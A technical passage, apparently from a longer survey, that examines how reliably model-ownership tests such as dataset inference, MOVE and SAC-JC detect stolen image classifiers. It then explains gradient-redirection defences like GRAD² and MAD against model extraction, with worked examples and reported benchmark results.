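The experiments are more worrying than the theory. In 2021, Li and colleagues randomly split the CIFAR-10 training images into two disjoint halves. They trained a VGG network on one half and a ResNet on the other, then used dataset inference to test whether either was stolen from the other. They also trained a second VGG on a noisy version of the first half.

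| Suspect | Supposed victim | Suspect's accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, second half | VGG, first half | 88.0% | 10⁻⁷ |
| VGG, first half | ResNet, second half | 87.7% | 10⁻⁵ |
| VGG, noisy first half | ResNet, second half | 85.0% | 10⁻⁴ |

Dataset inference flagged all three models as stolen, although each was trained independently. This result is Li and colleagues' main argument for embedding an external feature instead.

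The paper's appendix casts some doubt on this test. It describes measuring the VGG and the ResNet each on its own half of the images. That is correct for training the meta-classifiers, but a suspect should be measured on the victim's images. The appendix also describes measuring the noisy VGG, which was used only as a suspect, on the clean version of its own half. If Li and colleagues ran the test that way, it would flag almost any model, because every model keeps its boundary away from its own training images.

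Szyller and colleagues ran a similar experiment and describe the correct procedure. They trained a victim model on one random half of the CIFAR-10 training images and an independent model on the other half. They used the official test images as the public set. The table gives averages over five runs with ten private images. "Difference" is the gap in average score between public and private images.

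| Model | CIFAR-10 difference | CIFAR-10 p-value | CIFAR-100 difference | CIFAR-100 p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 1.62 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.80 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Independent, other half | 1.14 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.32 | 10⁻² |
| Independent, public images | −0.29 | 0.46 | −0.37 | 0.67 |

The evidence against the innocent model in the second row grew stronger with more images, up to 100. Training the meta-classifier on more data and making it larger did not fix the problem, and the p-values on CIFAR-10 were still about 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁷.

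The last row shows why Maini and colleagues had not noticed the problem. Their independent model had trained on the public images that the test uses for comparison, which makes a model more confident on those images and so makes it look innocent. A competitor in a real dispute would have trained on neither the public images nor the owner's training data.

The result for the other half is still puzzling. That model had seen neither the victim's images nor the test images, so it should have treated them alike, and the t-test should have flagged it at about the rate set by the significance level. Szyller and colleagues prove that two networks trained on similar data have similar margins on average. That would make the victim and the innocent model hard to tell apart, but it doesn't explain why the innocent model's boundary would lie further from the victim's images than from the test images.

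The two sets of images may differ, or the official code for dataset inference, which both groups used, may have a fault. Replacing the test images with a third random portion of the training images would help settle this. If the gap disappeared, the false accusations would come from the choice of public images.

Dataset inference can also miss thefts. When Szyller and colleagues adversarially trained a model on the victim's own data, the test's p-value on CIFAR-10 was 0.15, too high to identify the model as stolen. Adversarial training lowered the model's accuracy from 92% to 86%. Using more noise in the test did not help detect the theft.

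### An unexplained change between the two MOVE papers

Li and colleagues also compared MOVE with dataset inference in their main tests. The verdict on the independent model reversed between the two versions of their paper, but the white-box p-values for all the stolen models stayed the same.

| Dataset inference, white-box | 2021 paper | MOVE paper |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, exact copy | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
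| CIFAR-10, independent model | 1.00 | 10⁻³¹ |
| ImageNet subset, exact copy | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| ImageNet subset, independent model | 0.98 | 10⁻¹⁰ |

The MOVE paper gives no reason for the change. The 2021 figures for CIFAR-10 match the white-box p-values that Maini and colleagues published, including the 1.00, so Li and colleagues probably took them from there. They may later have run the test themselves on an independent model whose training data resembled the victim's, in line with their experiment on the two halves.

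The new figures are hard to accept as results of a single experiment. An exact copy should produce the strongest evidence, yet the independent model's p-value is 27 orders of magnitude smaller than the copy's. Li and colleagues also added black-box results, with CIFAR-10 p-values of 10⁻³⁹ for the exact copy and 10⁻³⁸ for the independent model. One would expect such close values if each model were measured on its own training images.

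The row matters because the MOVE paper presents MOVE as the only method that gave the right verdict in every case. With the 2021 figures, dataset inference would also have passed all the white-box tests on the ImageNet subset. But it made at least one other mistake, missing a distilled copy in the black-box test on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues did not report MOVE's verdict on the models trained on separate halves.

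### Why a tiny p-value against one twin is not enough

Because MOVE compares the suspect with a single twin, its p-value does not reflect how much honest models differ from one another.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the average meta-classifier score of honest models has a standard deviation of 0.02 across models, and that the difference between suspect and twin has a standard deviation of 0.1 across images. The owner accuses whenever the p-value is below 0.01.

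| Images in the test | Honest suspects flagged |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3% |
| 100 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 40% |

With more images, the test detects smaller differences between the suspect and the twin, including ones unrelated to theft. With enough images, the owner would flag every honest model that scores above the twin, which is half of them. The real share could be higher because the owner trained the meta-classifier to give this particular twin low scores.

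In Li and colleagues' experiments, the independent models' average scores differed from the twin's by about 0.0001 or less, so such models may vary much less than in this example. But the experiments included very few models, and differences this small can still produce small p-values, as they did for copies of the CLIP-based victim.

A competitor's model might also learn the planted feature without being copied from the owner's. Some developers train on restyled images to make a classifier rely less on texture, and the training data for large pre-trained networks often includes paintings. An owner could test for this by running the meta-classifier on many independent models, including some trained on art, and checking whether the suspect scores higher than nearly all of them.

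### What four independent models can show

SAC-JC does use several independent models, but only four, and the one closest to the victim sets the threshold.

If an innocent suspect comes from the same population as these four models, each of the five is equally likely to be the closest to the victim. The suspect therefore has a 20% chance of falling under the threshold, which is the expected false positive rate. The actual rate depends on which four models the owner obtained. If a given threshold has a false positive rate of *r*, the chance that all four models lie above it is (1 − *r*)⁴. For *r* = 1%, that chance is about 96%, so the rule has only about a 4% chance of producing a threshold with a false positive rate of 1% or less.

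The published F1 scores fit this reasoning fairly well. On Tiny-ImageNet, Guan and colleagues report an AUC of 1.00 but an F1 of 0.92 against most thefts. Since the AUC is perfect, the lower F1 must come from independent models wrongly flagged as stolen. With 20 stolen and 20 independent models, an F1 of 0.92 means three or four were wrongly flagged. The same calculation for fine-tuned copies on the facial-emotion data gives zero to four, depending on the victim's architecture. On CIFAR-10, the F1 for fine-tuned copies was 1.00, which implies that no independent models were flagged.

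If the owner sets the threshold at the smallest distance found among independent models, an expected false positive rate of 1% requires 99 such models. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1%, the owner needs 299. An owner who assumes that the distances follow a bell curve needs fewer, but with only four models, the threshold would have to be about seven standard deviations below their average for the same confidence, and many copies would probably go undetected.

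Even a low false positive rate can lead to mostly false accusations if the owner tests many models. Suppose an owner screens 1,000 rival products, ten of which are copies, with a test that catches nine of the ten. If the test also flags 1% of the 990 independently trained models, the owner will wrongly accuse about ten of them, slightly more than the number of copies caught.

| False positive rate | Innocent models flagged | Share of accusations that are correct |
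|---|---|---|
| 20% | 198 | 4% |
| 5% | about 50 | 15% |
| 1% | about 10 | 48% |

If an owner has other grounds for suspicion, such as a customer account that sent 200,000 queries shortly before a rival's launch, theft is much more likely before the test is run. The same test result would then make a far stronger case that the rival's model was stolen.

### A simple baseline that matches complex fingerprints

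A false positive rate also depends on which independently trained models the researchers include in their tests. Godinot and colleagues point out that fingerprints have no theoretical guarantee against false alarms, so the rate has to be measured with realistic tests. Their baseline, which compares models by the mistakes they share, shows that the existing tests are easy.

The Anna Karenina Heuristic takes its name from Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Accurate models give the same right answers, but independently trained models should make different mistakes. The owner picks an image that the victim gets wrong and flags the suspect if it returns the same wrong label. An unaltered copy always matches. The owner can make the verdict more reliable by repeating the test on other images and taking a majority vote.

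The vote protects an independently trained model only if that model shares fewer than half of the victim's mistakes. In the earlier example, a 90% accurate victim and a 95% accurate independent model disagree on 12% of inputs, so the independent model can match at most 30% of the mistakes. A vote over 50 images would then flag it about once in a thousand times, if the images behave independently. If the independent model is only 90% accurate, it could share up to 80% of the mistakes. The vote would then flag it almost every time, and using more images would make the wrong verdict more certain.

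Godinot and colleagues divide every fingerprint into three components, which makes it possible to compare methods part by part.

| Component | Options in the literature | SAC's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Random images, adversarial examples, the victim's mistakes, or altered versions of an image | The victim's mistakes or altered images |
| Representation | The outputs themselves, similarities within chosen pairs, or similarities between all pairs | All pairs |
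| Detection | A distance with a threshold, or a trained classifier | A distance |

They rebuilt SAC, IPGuard, ModelDiff and ZestOfLIME (which queries many altered versions of each image) and recombined their parts into about 100 new fingerprints. Many combinations did worse than the originals. One of the better changes, starting IPGuard's search for adversarial examples from images the victim model misclassifies, raised the detection rate on the ModelReuse benchmark by 10 percentage points.

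With 100 queries and a false positive rate of 5%, the baseline, SAC, IPGuard and ModelDiff all detected every exact, quantised, fine-tuned and transferred copy. (A quantised copy stores its parameters with less precision.) Copies extracted from labels were much harder to detect, and only SAC did better than the baseline on them. Comparing answers on random images caught 7% of these copies, ModelDiff caught 14% and ZestOfLIME 38%.

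The baseline therefore performs about as well as complex methods partly because most of the thefts in these benchmarks are easy to detect. The choice of models in Guan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 benchmark also helps, because the clear gap between copies and independent models favours SAC and the baseline, which both use the victim's mistakes. The overlap between the two groups on ModelReuse is a better warning of what an owner might face, because a threshold that catches most copies there would also flag many independent models.

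Checking whether a suspect model repeats the victim's mistakes does not work well for every task. Guan and colleagues tried a version of this test on face verification, using compressed photographs that the victim gets wrong. Its average AUC was 0.44, compared with 0.98 for SAC-JC. For copies with every layer fine-tuned, the AUC was 0.00, so the test would have ranked every independent model as more suspicious than every copy.

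### When the accuser is dishonest

A company that wants to harm a competitor can also break the rules by searching for test inputs that make the competitor's independently trained model look stolen.

An accuser can easily use SAC to make an independently trained rival look stolen if the rival's service returns labels. Suppose the accuser sends the rival 500 images that the accuser's own model gets wrong, and the rival gives the same wrong label on 50 of them. The accuser keeps only those 50. Because the two models label all 50 identically, their similarity matrices are identical and the distance is 0. Other independent models will usually have larger distances because they were not used to select the images. Someone who sees only the 50 images cannot tell that the accuser discarded the other 450.

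MOVE gives a dishonest accuser more to manipulate, because the accuser trains both the twin and the meta-classifier. A meta-classifier that gives a high score to every model except the twin would make any rival's model look stolen. The accuser could also repeat the test with different combinations of painting, twin and meta-classifier until one gives a false positive. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of a false positive, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one p-value below 0.01.

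Even when dataset inference works as intended, it shows only that a model learned from certain images, not who owned them. An accuser could therefore take public images that a rival is known to have used and present them as a private training set.

A dated commitment would prevent some of this. Before the rival's model appears, the owner would deposit a short code computed from the owner's model file, the test inputs, the threshold and the software. Any later change would produce a different code, so the owner could not choose images to suit a particular suspect. The registry that Li and colleagues propose for commercial models could also hold these codes.

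Registration dates would also help to show who copied whom, provided the owner registered before the thief did. SAC's distance is the same in both directions, so a thief could use it to accuse the owner with equally strong evidence.

An accuser who makes a commitment can still deposit images that nearly all classifiers get wrong in the same way. Those images would make future rivals' models look stolen, even if the accuser had never heard of those rivals. A neutral party can guard against this by choosing the inputs and running the same test on a large group of independent models. If many of them also appear stolen, the result is not evidence against the suspect.

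A neutral party could do this fairly easily for SAC-JC, which needs only ordinary photographs, JPEG compression and query access to both models. For MOVE, the neutral party would have to train the twin and the meta-classifier itself from the owner's data, then test them on independent models that the owner had not chosen.

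## How does gradient redirection spoil a copy while it is being trained?

Gradient redirection makes a stolen model worse during training, whereas SAC and MOVE provide evidence after a theft. The owner slightly alters each posterior before returning it, so that training on the altered posteriors moves the copy's parameters in a direction the owner has chosen. Mazeika and colleagues built a defence, GRAD², on this idea. In one test it raised the error rate of a copied CIFAR-10 classifier from 9% to 16.4% and made the owner's model one percentage point less accurate. Much smaller alterations had almost no effect on the copy.

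### How the owner's answers steer the copy

When a thief trains on a query *x* and the posterior *y* that came back for it, the copy's parameters move in the direction Σᵢ yᵢ ∇ log f(x)ᵢ. This sum is easier to work with as a product. Let *G* be a table with one row per class and one column per parameter, where row *i* lists how quickly the logarithm of the copy's probability for class *i* would rise as each parameter grew. (Mathematicians call *G* the Jacobian of the copy's log-probabilities.) The update is then

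yᵀG,

which adds up the rows of *G* after multiplying each by the probability that the victim returned for that class. The thief chooses the queries, the network and the size of each step, but the owner supplies the weights. If the owner returns an altered posterior ỹ, the update changes by exactly (ỹ − y)ᵀG.

Suppose a copy has just three parameters, one score for each of three classes, and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax. The update to each score is the returned probability minus the copy's own. If the victim model returns 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for deer, and the copy currently gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the updates are +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. If the owner changes the returned probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the updates become +0.1, 0 and −0.1. The cat score rises half as much, and the dog score, which was too high, doesn't change.

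The owner's control is limited because the weights must form a valid posterior. With ten classes, every possible update is a mixture of the ten rows of *G*, even if the network has millions of parameters. The owner also can't see *G*, which depends on the thief's private network.

### Earlier defences that alter the answers

The first defences of this kind did not use *G* at all. Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, proposed Reverse Sigmoid, which replaces each probability yⱼ with

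ŷⱼ = α [yⱼ − β(s(γ s⁻¹(yⱼ)) − ½)].

Here *s* is the sigmoid function, s(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and *s*⁻¹ is its inverse. The owner chooses β and γ, and α rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula can map different probabilities to the same value. With β = 1 and γ = 0.2, for example, 0.01 and 0.13 both become about 0.22 before rescaling, so a thief who sees the result cannot tell which one the victim produced.

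In Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, a copy made with 19,200 queries agreed with the undefended victim on 82% of images. With Reverse Sigmoid, agreement fell to 40%, while the victim's accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%. But Reverse Sigmoid usually leaves the most probable class in first place, so a thief can ignore the probabilities and train on the top labels. Lee and colleagues found that this raised agreement to 78%, although it took 19,200 queries, compared with 4,800 to reach the same level with unaltered probabilities.

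A defence that preserves the top label cannot reduce a copy's accuracy below what a thief would get by training on labels alone. How much protection that gives depends on the task. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) found in *Prediction Poisoning* that using only labels lowered the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets copy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 23.4 points on CUB200.

Orekondy and colleagues' own defence, MAD (maximising angular deviation), was the first to aim at the thief's gradient. It looks for an altered posterior whose update points as far away as possible from the honest update, by maximising

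2(1 − cos of the angle between ỹᵀG and yᵀG).

The owner doesn't know the thief's network, so they compute *G* on a surrogate model. They then try each posterior that puts all the probability on one class, keep the one whose update deviates most, and mix as much of it into the true posterior as the limit on alterations allows. This shortcut considers only the most extreme posteriors, so it may miss the best small alteration.

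In Orekondy and colleagues' tests on MNIST, MAD cut the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets copy from 99.1% to 69.8% and lowered the accuracy of the owner's model by less than one point. On CUB200, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the owner's by two points. Yet even when the owner knew the thief's parameters, alterations that kept the CIFAR-10 victim usable turned the average update by only about 25 degrees. A step at that angle still makes about 91% as much progress in the direction of the unaltered update, so the copy mostly learns more slowly. Only a turn of more than 90 degrees makes the copy worse on the training example.

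The main drawback of MAD is that it is slow. Filling in *G* takes one backward pass through the surrogate for every class. A backward pass works back from a network's output to calculate the gradient of its parameters. MAD raised the time to answer a CIFAR-10 query from 1.9 milliseconds to 8.6, and for a model with 256 classes it raised the time from 4.9 milliseconds to 816. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next words or word fragments, so the same calculation would be far too slow.

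Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, criticise MAD for altering every answer, including those to honest customers. They also found that the altered posteriors still carry much of the original information. When they made MAD's changes large enough that the victim's top label was always wrong, copies of an MNIST model and a flower classifier still reached about 50% accuracy.

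Their alternative, Adaptive Misinformation, gives false answers only to queries that look unfamiliar. It assumes that thieves lack images like the victim's training data, and it treats the victim's highest probability as a sign of familiarity. The owner trains a second model, the misinformation model, to give wrong answers, and returns

ỹ = (1 − α)y + αm, with α = 1/(1 + exp(1000(max y − τ))).

Here *m* is the misinformation model's posterior and τ is a threshold. The factor of 1,000 makes the formula behave like a switch. If τ is 0.8, a query with a top probability of 0.81 gets an almost unaltered answer, and one with 0.79 gets almost pure misinformation. The method requires one extra model and less than doubles the computation.

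On a task with 17 kinds of flowers, Adaptive Misinformation reduced a copy's accuracy to 14.3%, compared with 63.6% for MAD. Both defences also lowered the victim's accuracy, from 98.2% to about 91%. This loss affects some customers more than others, since those who send blurred or unusual photographs get deliberately wrong answers.

### Choosing the best small alteration

Gradient redirection keeps MAD's idea of steering the update but lets the owner choose where to steer it. The owner picks a target direction *z*, a list with one number for each parameter, and looks for the valid posterior that pushes the update furthest in that direction:

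maximise ỹᵀGz
subject to Σᵢ ỹᵢ = 1, ỹᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ |ỹᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ ε.

The last condition limits the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all the probabilities. Moving 0.05 of probability from one class to another changes two entries by 0.05 each, so the distance is 0.1. The largest possible distance is 2, when all the probability moves to other classes.

The product *Gz* has just one number per class. It measures how far the update would go in direction *z* if the owner put all the probability on that class, so it works like a price list. The owner wants as much probability as possible on the class with the highest value and wants to take it from the classes with the lowest values:

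1. Sort the classes by their value in *Gz*.
2. Add ε/2 to the probability of the most valuable class, or raise it to 1 if it is already closer to 1 than that.
3. Take the same total from the other classes, starting with the least valuable. If a class reaches 0, continue with the next.

Suppose there are four classes, the victim's posterior is 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 and 0, and ε is 0.4. The owner can then move 0.2 of the probability between classes.

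| Class | Posterior *y* | Value in *Gz* | Change | Returned posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2 | +0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Class 3 has the highest value, so its probability rises by 0.2. Class 2 has the lowest value, but its probability can fall by only 0.1. Class 4 has the next lowest value but already has zero probability, so the remaining 0.1 comes from class 1. This raises the objective from 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.65 for the original posterior to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.10 for the altered one. Class 1 is still the top label, so a customer who needs only the label gets the same answer.

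MAD's way of altering the posterior is less efficient. Mixing the honest posterior with an answer of pure class 3, up to the same distance of 0.4, gives 0.525, 0.075, 0.4 and 0. The objective is then 0.99 instead of 1.10, because mixing reduces the probability of every other class by the same fraction and so leaves some on class 2, the worst one. Mazeika and colleagues report that when they set *z* to point opposite to the honest update, gradient redirection also outperformed MAD at MAD's own aim of turning the update away from the honest direction.

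The three conditions allow the top label to change. In the example, any ε above 0.6 would put class 3 ahead of class 1. The label cannot change when the leading class is ahead of every other class by more than ε, so the owner's mistakes will come from images for which the victim model's top probabilities were close.

### Why no other alteration does better

The problem is a linear programme because the objective and the conditions involve only sums of the unknown probabilities and their absolute changes. General software can solve it, but with tens of thousands of classes the table of conditions for a single query would take more than 10 gigabytes of memory. The sorting method gives an equally good answer in far less time and memory.

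To see why, suppose the owner takes the whole 0.2 in the example from class 1. The probabilities become 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 0, and the objective is 0.95. Moving 0.1 from class 2 back to class 1 leaves the total distance unchanged and raises the objective by 0.1 × (0.5 − (−1)) = 0.15. The same trade works whenever a less valuable class still has probability and a more valuable one has lost some. A similar trade improves any answer that gives extra probability to a class other than the most valuable one. Only the method's answer cannot be improved by such trades.

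Mazeika and colleagues prove this by induction. They first show that the most valuable class must receive as much as the limit allows and the least valuable class must lose as much as it can. If the least valuable class reaches 0, removing it leaves the same kind of problem with one class fewer, so repeating the argument covers every class. The structure resembles the fractional knapsack problem, in which the best way to fill a bag with divisible goods is to take the most valuable per kilogram first.

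Sorting *n* classes takes time proportional to *n* log *n*, and the remaining steps go through the list at most once, so the whole method runs in O(*n* log *n*) time.

### Finding the values without building the table

The sorting method needs only *Gz*, but computing *G* first would bring back MAD's cost. For a network with 24 million parameters and 200 classes, roughly the size of the bird classifier, *G* would have almost five billion entries. Double backpropagation avoids this:

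1. Run the query through the surrogate and compute the loss for some posterior ỹ.
2. Make one backward pass, which gives the update ỹᵀG directly, with no need for the separate rows.
3. Multiply the update by *z*, parameter by parameter, and add up the products. The result is a single number, ỹᵀGz.
4. Differentiate that number with respect to the entries of ỹ. Since it is a weighted sum of those entries, its derivatives are the weights, which are the values in *Gz*.

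The second differentiation has to go back through the first, hence the name. In their conference slides, Mazeika and colleagues say the whole computation takes about three extra forward passes, however many classes there are.

*Gz* also gives the rate at which each of the surrogate's log-probabilities would change if all its parameters moved slightly in direction *z*. In the example, a movement of 0.001 times *z* would raise the log-probability of class 3 by about 0.002 and lower that of class 2 by about 0.001. The owner therefore shifts probability towards the class that the surrogate would favour more after moving in the direction the owner wants.

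In Mazeika and colleagues' timings, GRAD² took 0.04 seconds per query on CIFAR-10, 0.28 on CIFAR-100 and 0.42 on CUB200, compared with 0.15, 1.21 and 2.66 for MAD. GRAD² was about four to six times faster, a smaller advantage than the theory suggests for 200 classes. Its time rose sevenfold from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, though only the last layer of the network changed. Sorting 100 numbers takes almost no time, so the increase probably comes from how they programmed the method. Orekondy and colleagues had measured 8.6 milliseconds for MAD on CIFAR-10, faster than both CIFAR-10 times above, but they used a different network and graphics card.

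### From the algorithm to GRAD²

The calculation so far assumes that the owner knows the thief's network. GRAD² replaces that network with a surrogate and uses one fixed target direction for every query.

Orekondy and colleagues had found that MAD worked better when the surrogate was an untrained network with random parameters than when it was a trained one. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by measuring how much altering the posteriors increased the cosine similarity between the thief's update and the target direction. Random surrogates scored very poorly. Surrogates trained on the thief's queries and the victim's answers did best, ahead of those trained on the owner's data. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that random networks had seemed better for MAD only because the trained ones had learned from the wrong images.

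The length of the surrogate's training also affected the strength of the defence. The copy's *G* changes throughout the thief's 50 passes through the data, but the altered posteriors are fixed once the owner returns them. A surrogate trained for 10 passes resembles the copy at an earlier stage than one trained for 40. Stopping after 10 gave the strongest defence in most tests, which suggests that redirecting the copy's training early does more harm.

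The fixed direction in GRAD² is a list of ones, so the owner tries to increase every parameter of the copy. Because the direction is the same for every image, the pushes add up across the thief's training set. MAD instead pushes each update away from the direction it would otherwise take. Those pushes can cancel out when one image would increase a parameter and another would decrease it. In Mazeika and colleagues' comparison, the fixed direction raised the copy's error substantially more than the varying one.

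Increasing all parameters is not especially harmful to a classifier, and other fixed directions might do more damage. But as with MOVE's white-box test, equivalent neurons may be in a different order in the two networks, so a direction that singles out particular parameters in the surrogate may be meaningless in the copy. A list of ones is the same in any order and exists for any architecture, which may still make it a good choice. This would fit a test in which GRAD² worked almost as well as before when the surrogate was a Wide ResNet and the thief used a VGG network.

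The surrogate's training data is the weakest part of this set-up. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the thief sends all the queries in one batch before training begins. For a CIFAR-10 victim, the owner receives 183,763 images from the thief and trains a surrogate on them before returning the first answer. This might be realistic for a service that accepts large files and sends results the next day, but an ordinary query interface has to answer the first image before the second arrives.

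The owner also doesn't know which customer is the thief, and a thief can split the queries among several accounts. Mazeika and colleagues note that a live service would have to keep retraining the surrogate as queries come in, but they did not test this. The first answers would rely on a surrogate with little relevant training. A surrogate trained on the owner's own images is always available, though their tests found it less effective. A later defence, *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), uses networks of that kind.

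### How much worse the copies were

Mazeika and colleagues tested GRAD² on the same three tasks as their undefended attacks, against thieves using related queries and thieves using unrelated ones. The related queries again came from ImageNet, with 161,653 for CIFAR-100 and 30,000 for CUB200. The unrelated queries came from CIFAR-10 for the CIFAR-100 task and from Caltech-256 for CUB200. They trained the victims and copies for the two CIFAR tasks from scratch, and started those for CUB200 from a network pre-trained on ImageNet.

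They compared defences that degraded the victim's outputs equally, measured either by the increase in the victim's error rate or by the average L1 distance between the honest and altered posteriors on the thief's queries. The first table shows the copy's error rate when each defence adds one percentage point to the victim's error. "Random" mixes the honest posterior with a randomly chosen wrong class.

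| Task and queries | No defence | Random | Adaptive Misinformation | MAD | GRAD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, related | 9.0% | 9.8% | 10.4% | 12.6% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-100, related | 35.5% | 38.5% | 38.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| CUB200, related | 40.3% | 48.5% | 53.8% | 49.6% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10, unrelated | 10.2% | 12.2% | 12.7% | 15.1% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100, unrelated | 44.5% | 50.9% | 47.6% | 52.2% | 55.2% |
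| CUB200, unrelated | 41.3% | 53.8% | 64.7% | 55.4% | 57.9% |

The clearest success was on CIFAR-10 with related queries, where GRAD² added 7.4 percentage points to the copy's error, about twice as much as MAD did. The copy was still usable, though, and classified 83.6% of the images correctly, compared with about 93% for the defended victim.

GRAD² had a smaller lead elsewhere. On CIFAR-100 with related queries, it was only 0.4 points ahead of MAD. On the bird photographs with unrelated queries, random changes to the posteriors added 12.5 points to the copy's error and GRAD² added 16.6, so redirecting the gradient accounted for only about a quarter of the effect.

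The second table shows the copy's error under GRAD² at three average L1 distances.

| Task and queries | No defence | Distance 0.1 | Distance 0.2 | Distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, related | 9.0% | 9.5% | 10.1% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-100, related | 35.5% | 36.5% | 37.7% | 44.1% |
| CUB200, related | 40.3% | 41.8% | 44.6% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10, unrelated | 10.2% | 10.6% | 11.7% | 17.0% |
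| CIFAR-100, unrelated | 44.5% | 46.3% | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| CUB200, unrelated | 41.3% | 42.5% | 46.1% | 58.3% |

At a distance of 0.1, GRAD² hardly protects the victim. The rise in the copy's error on CIFAR-10, from 9.0% to 9.5%, is close to the random variation between training runs. For comparison, the copy trained against MAD at the same distance had an error of 8.7%, slightly lower than with no defense.

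In every row, the error at a distance of 0.5 is within two points of the error in the first table. A one-point loss of accuracy therefore corresponded to an average distance of around 0.5, which means that about a quarter of the probability in a typical answer to the thief moved between classes. Most of this change doesn't affect accuracy, because a class with a probability of 0.99 can fall to 0.74 and still come first. A customer who uses the probabilities to decide which images a person should check would be much worse off than the one-point loss suggests. Mazeika and colleagues proposed GRAD² partly so that companies could share more of their posteriors, and such large changes work against that aim.

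Reverse Sigmoid has the same problem in a more extreme form. It seldom changes the top label, so it seems almost harmless when judged by accuracy. But it had shifted the victim's answers by more than 1.0 on average before the victim lost a single point of accuracy, so Mazeika and colleagues left it out of the comparison at equal accuracy. At distances up to 0.5, it did about as well as random alterations on the CIFAR tasks and mostly worse on the birds.

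### Where other defences do better

Adaptive Misinformation was the best defence for birds when the thief used unrelated queries. It raised the copy's error to 64.7% when the victim's error rose by one percentage point and to 70.6% when it rose by two, compared with 57.9% and 60.7% for GRAD². It also did better on CIFAR-100 with unrelated queries at a distance of 0.5, where the copy's error was 61.2%, compared with 56.8% for GRAD². Unrelated queries suit Adaptive Misinformation because their images are easy to recognise as unfamiliar.

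Adaptive Misinformation did surprisingly well on birds with related queries. When the victim's error was allowed to rise by two points, it raised the copy's error to 58.6%, against 56.4% for GRAD², and at five points it raised it to 66.8%, against 60.7%. Mazeika and colleagues drew these queries from ImageNet categories that overlap with CUB200, but many of the species may still have been new to the victim. On CIFAR-10 with related queries, where the thief's pictures fit the victim's ten classes better, Adaptive Misinformation added only 1.4 points to the copy's error at the one-point budget. An owner who expects thieves to have data that fits the victim's classes well would do better with GRAD².

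MAD caused the highest copy error in three comparisons, all with unrelated queries. On the birds, its copy had an error of 43.4% at a distance of 0.1 and 47.6% at 0.2, compared with 42.5% and 46.1% for GRAD². On CIFAR-10, when the defense added five points to the victim's error, the copy's error was 25.9% with MAD and 22.4% with GRAD², but few owners would accept a loss of five points on a model that is 94% accurate.

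*GraphIP-Bench* (2026), a later study by other researchers, compares defences for a different kind of model, the graph neural network. These models classify the points in a network of connections, such as papers linked by citations. Gradient redirection was the only defence that consistently lowered copies' agreement with the victim, compared with using no defence, but only on two graphs where the victim itself was fragile. On other graphs, agreement stayed the same or rose slightly.

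### Training on the top label alone

As with Reverse Sigmoid, a thief who suspects that the owner has altered the probabilities can ignore them and keep only the label. In the four-class example, the altered posterior (0.6, 0, 0.4, 0) still gives class 1 the highest probability, so the thief gets the same label as from the unaltered posterior.

Mazeika and colleagues compared training on labels with training on the altered posteriors, using unrelated queries on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Training on labels gave a worse copy when the alterations were small, because the thief lost useful information and gained little protection. The label-trained copy held its accuracy better when the alterations were large. They conclude that GRAD² remains a strong defence, since the label-trained copies had a higher error in most settings.

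That comparison underestimates the thief, who doesn't have to choose one method in advance. With a few hundred correctly labelled images, the thief can train one copy on labels and another on posteriors, test both, and keep the better one. The owner can therefore count on only the lower of the two error rates at each level of alteration.

GRAD² has one advantage over defences that always preserve the top label. It changes that label when the victim's confidence is low, which is likely to happen more often on a thief's unrelated pictures than on an honest customer's, so some of the labels the thief collects will be wrong. Orekondy and colleagues saw a similar effect with MAD. A copy trained on labels was still nine points less accurate than it would have been without the defence, but it lost almost no accuracy against a version of MAD that never changed the top label.

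A thief who knows how the defence works can try to estimate the original posterior from the altered one, which is less crude than discarding the probabilities. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) presents a later defence designed with such attacks in mind.

### Planting a hidden watermark in the copy

Since the owner is free to choose *z*, gradient redirection can also teach the copy something specific. Suppose the owner wants the copy to give a secret image *x*_w a chosen label *y*_w. The owner sets

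z = −∇H(y_w, f(x_w)),

which is the update the copy would make if the thief had trained on that image with that label. Pushing other updates in this direction raises the copy's confidence in the chosen label, even though the thief never sees the secret image.

This would combine a perturbation defence with proof of ownership. The victim would not need a mark, since only models trained on the victim's answers would carry it. It would also improve on DAWN, which marks a copy by returning wrong labels for some of the thief's own queries. A thief who stores those queries has every marked image in the training set, but with gradient redirection the victim's owner could choose an image that the thief has never had.

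Mazeika and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with thieves who used unrelated queries. They planted one image and label at a time, chosen at random from the victim's test set, and averaged each experiment over three attempts. The copies gave the planted label a much higher probability on the planted image than on other test images.

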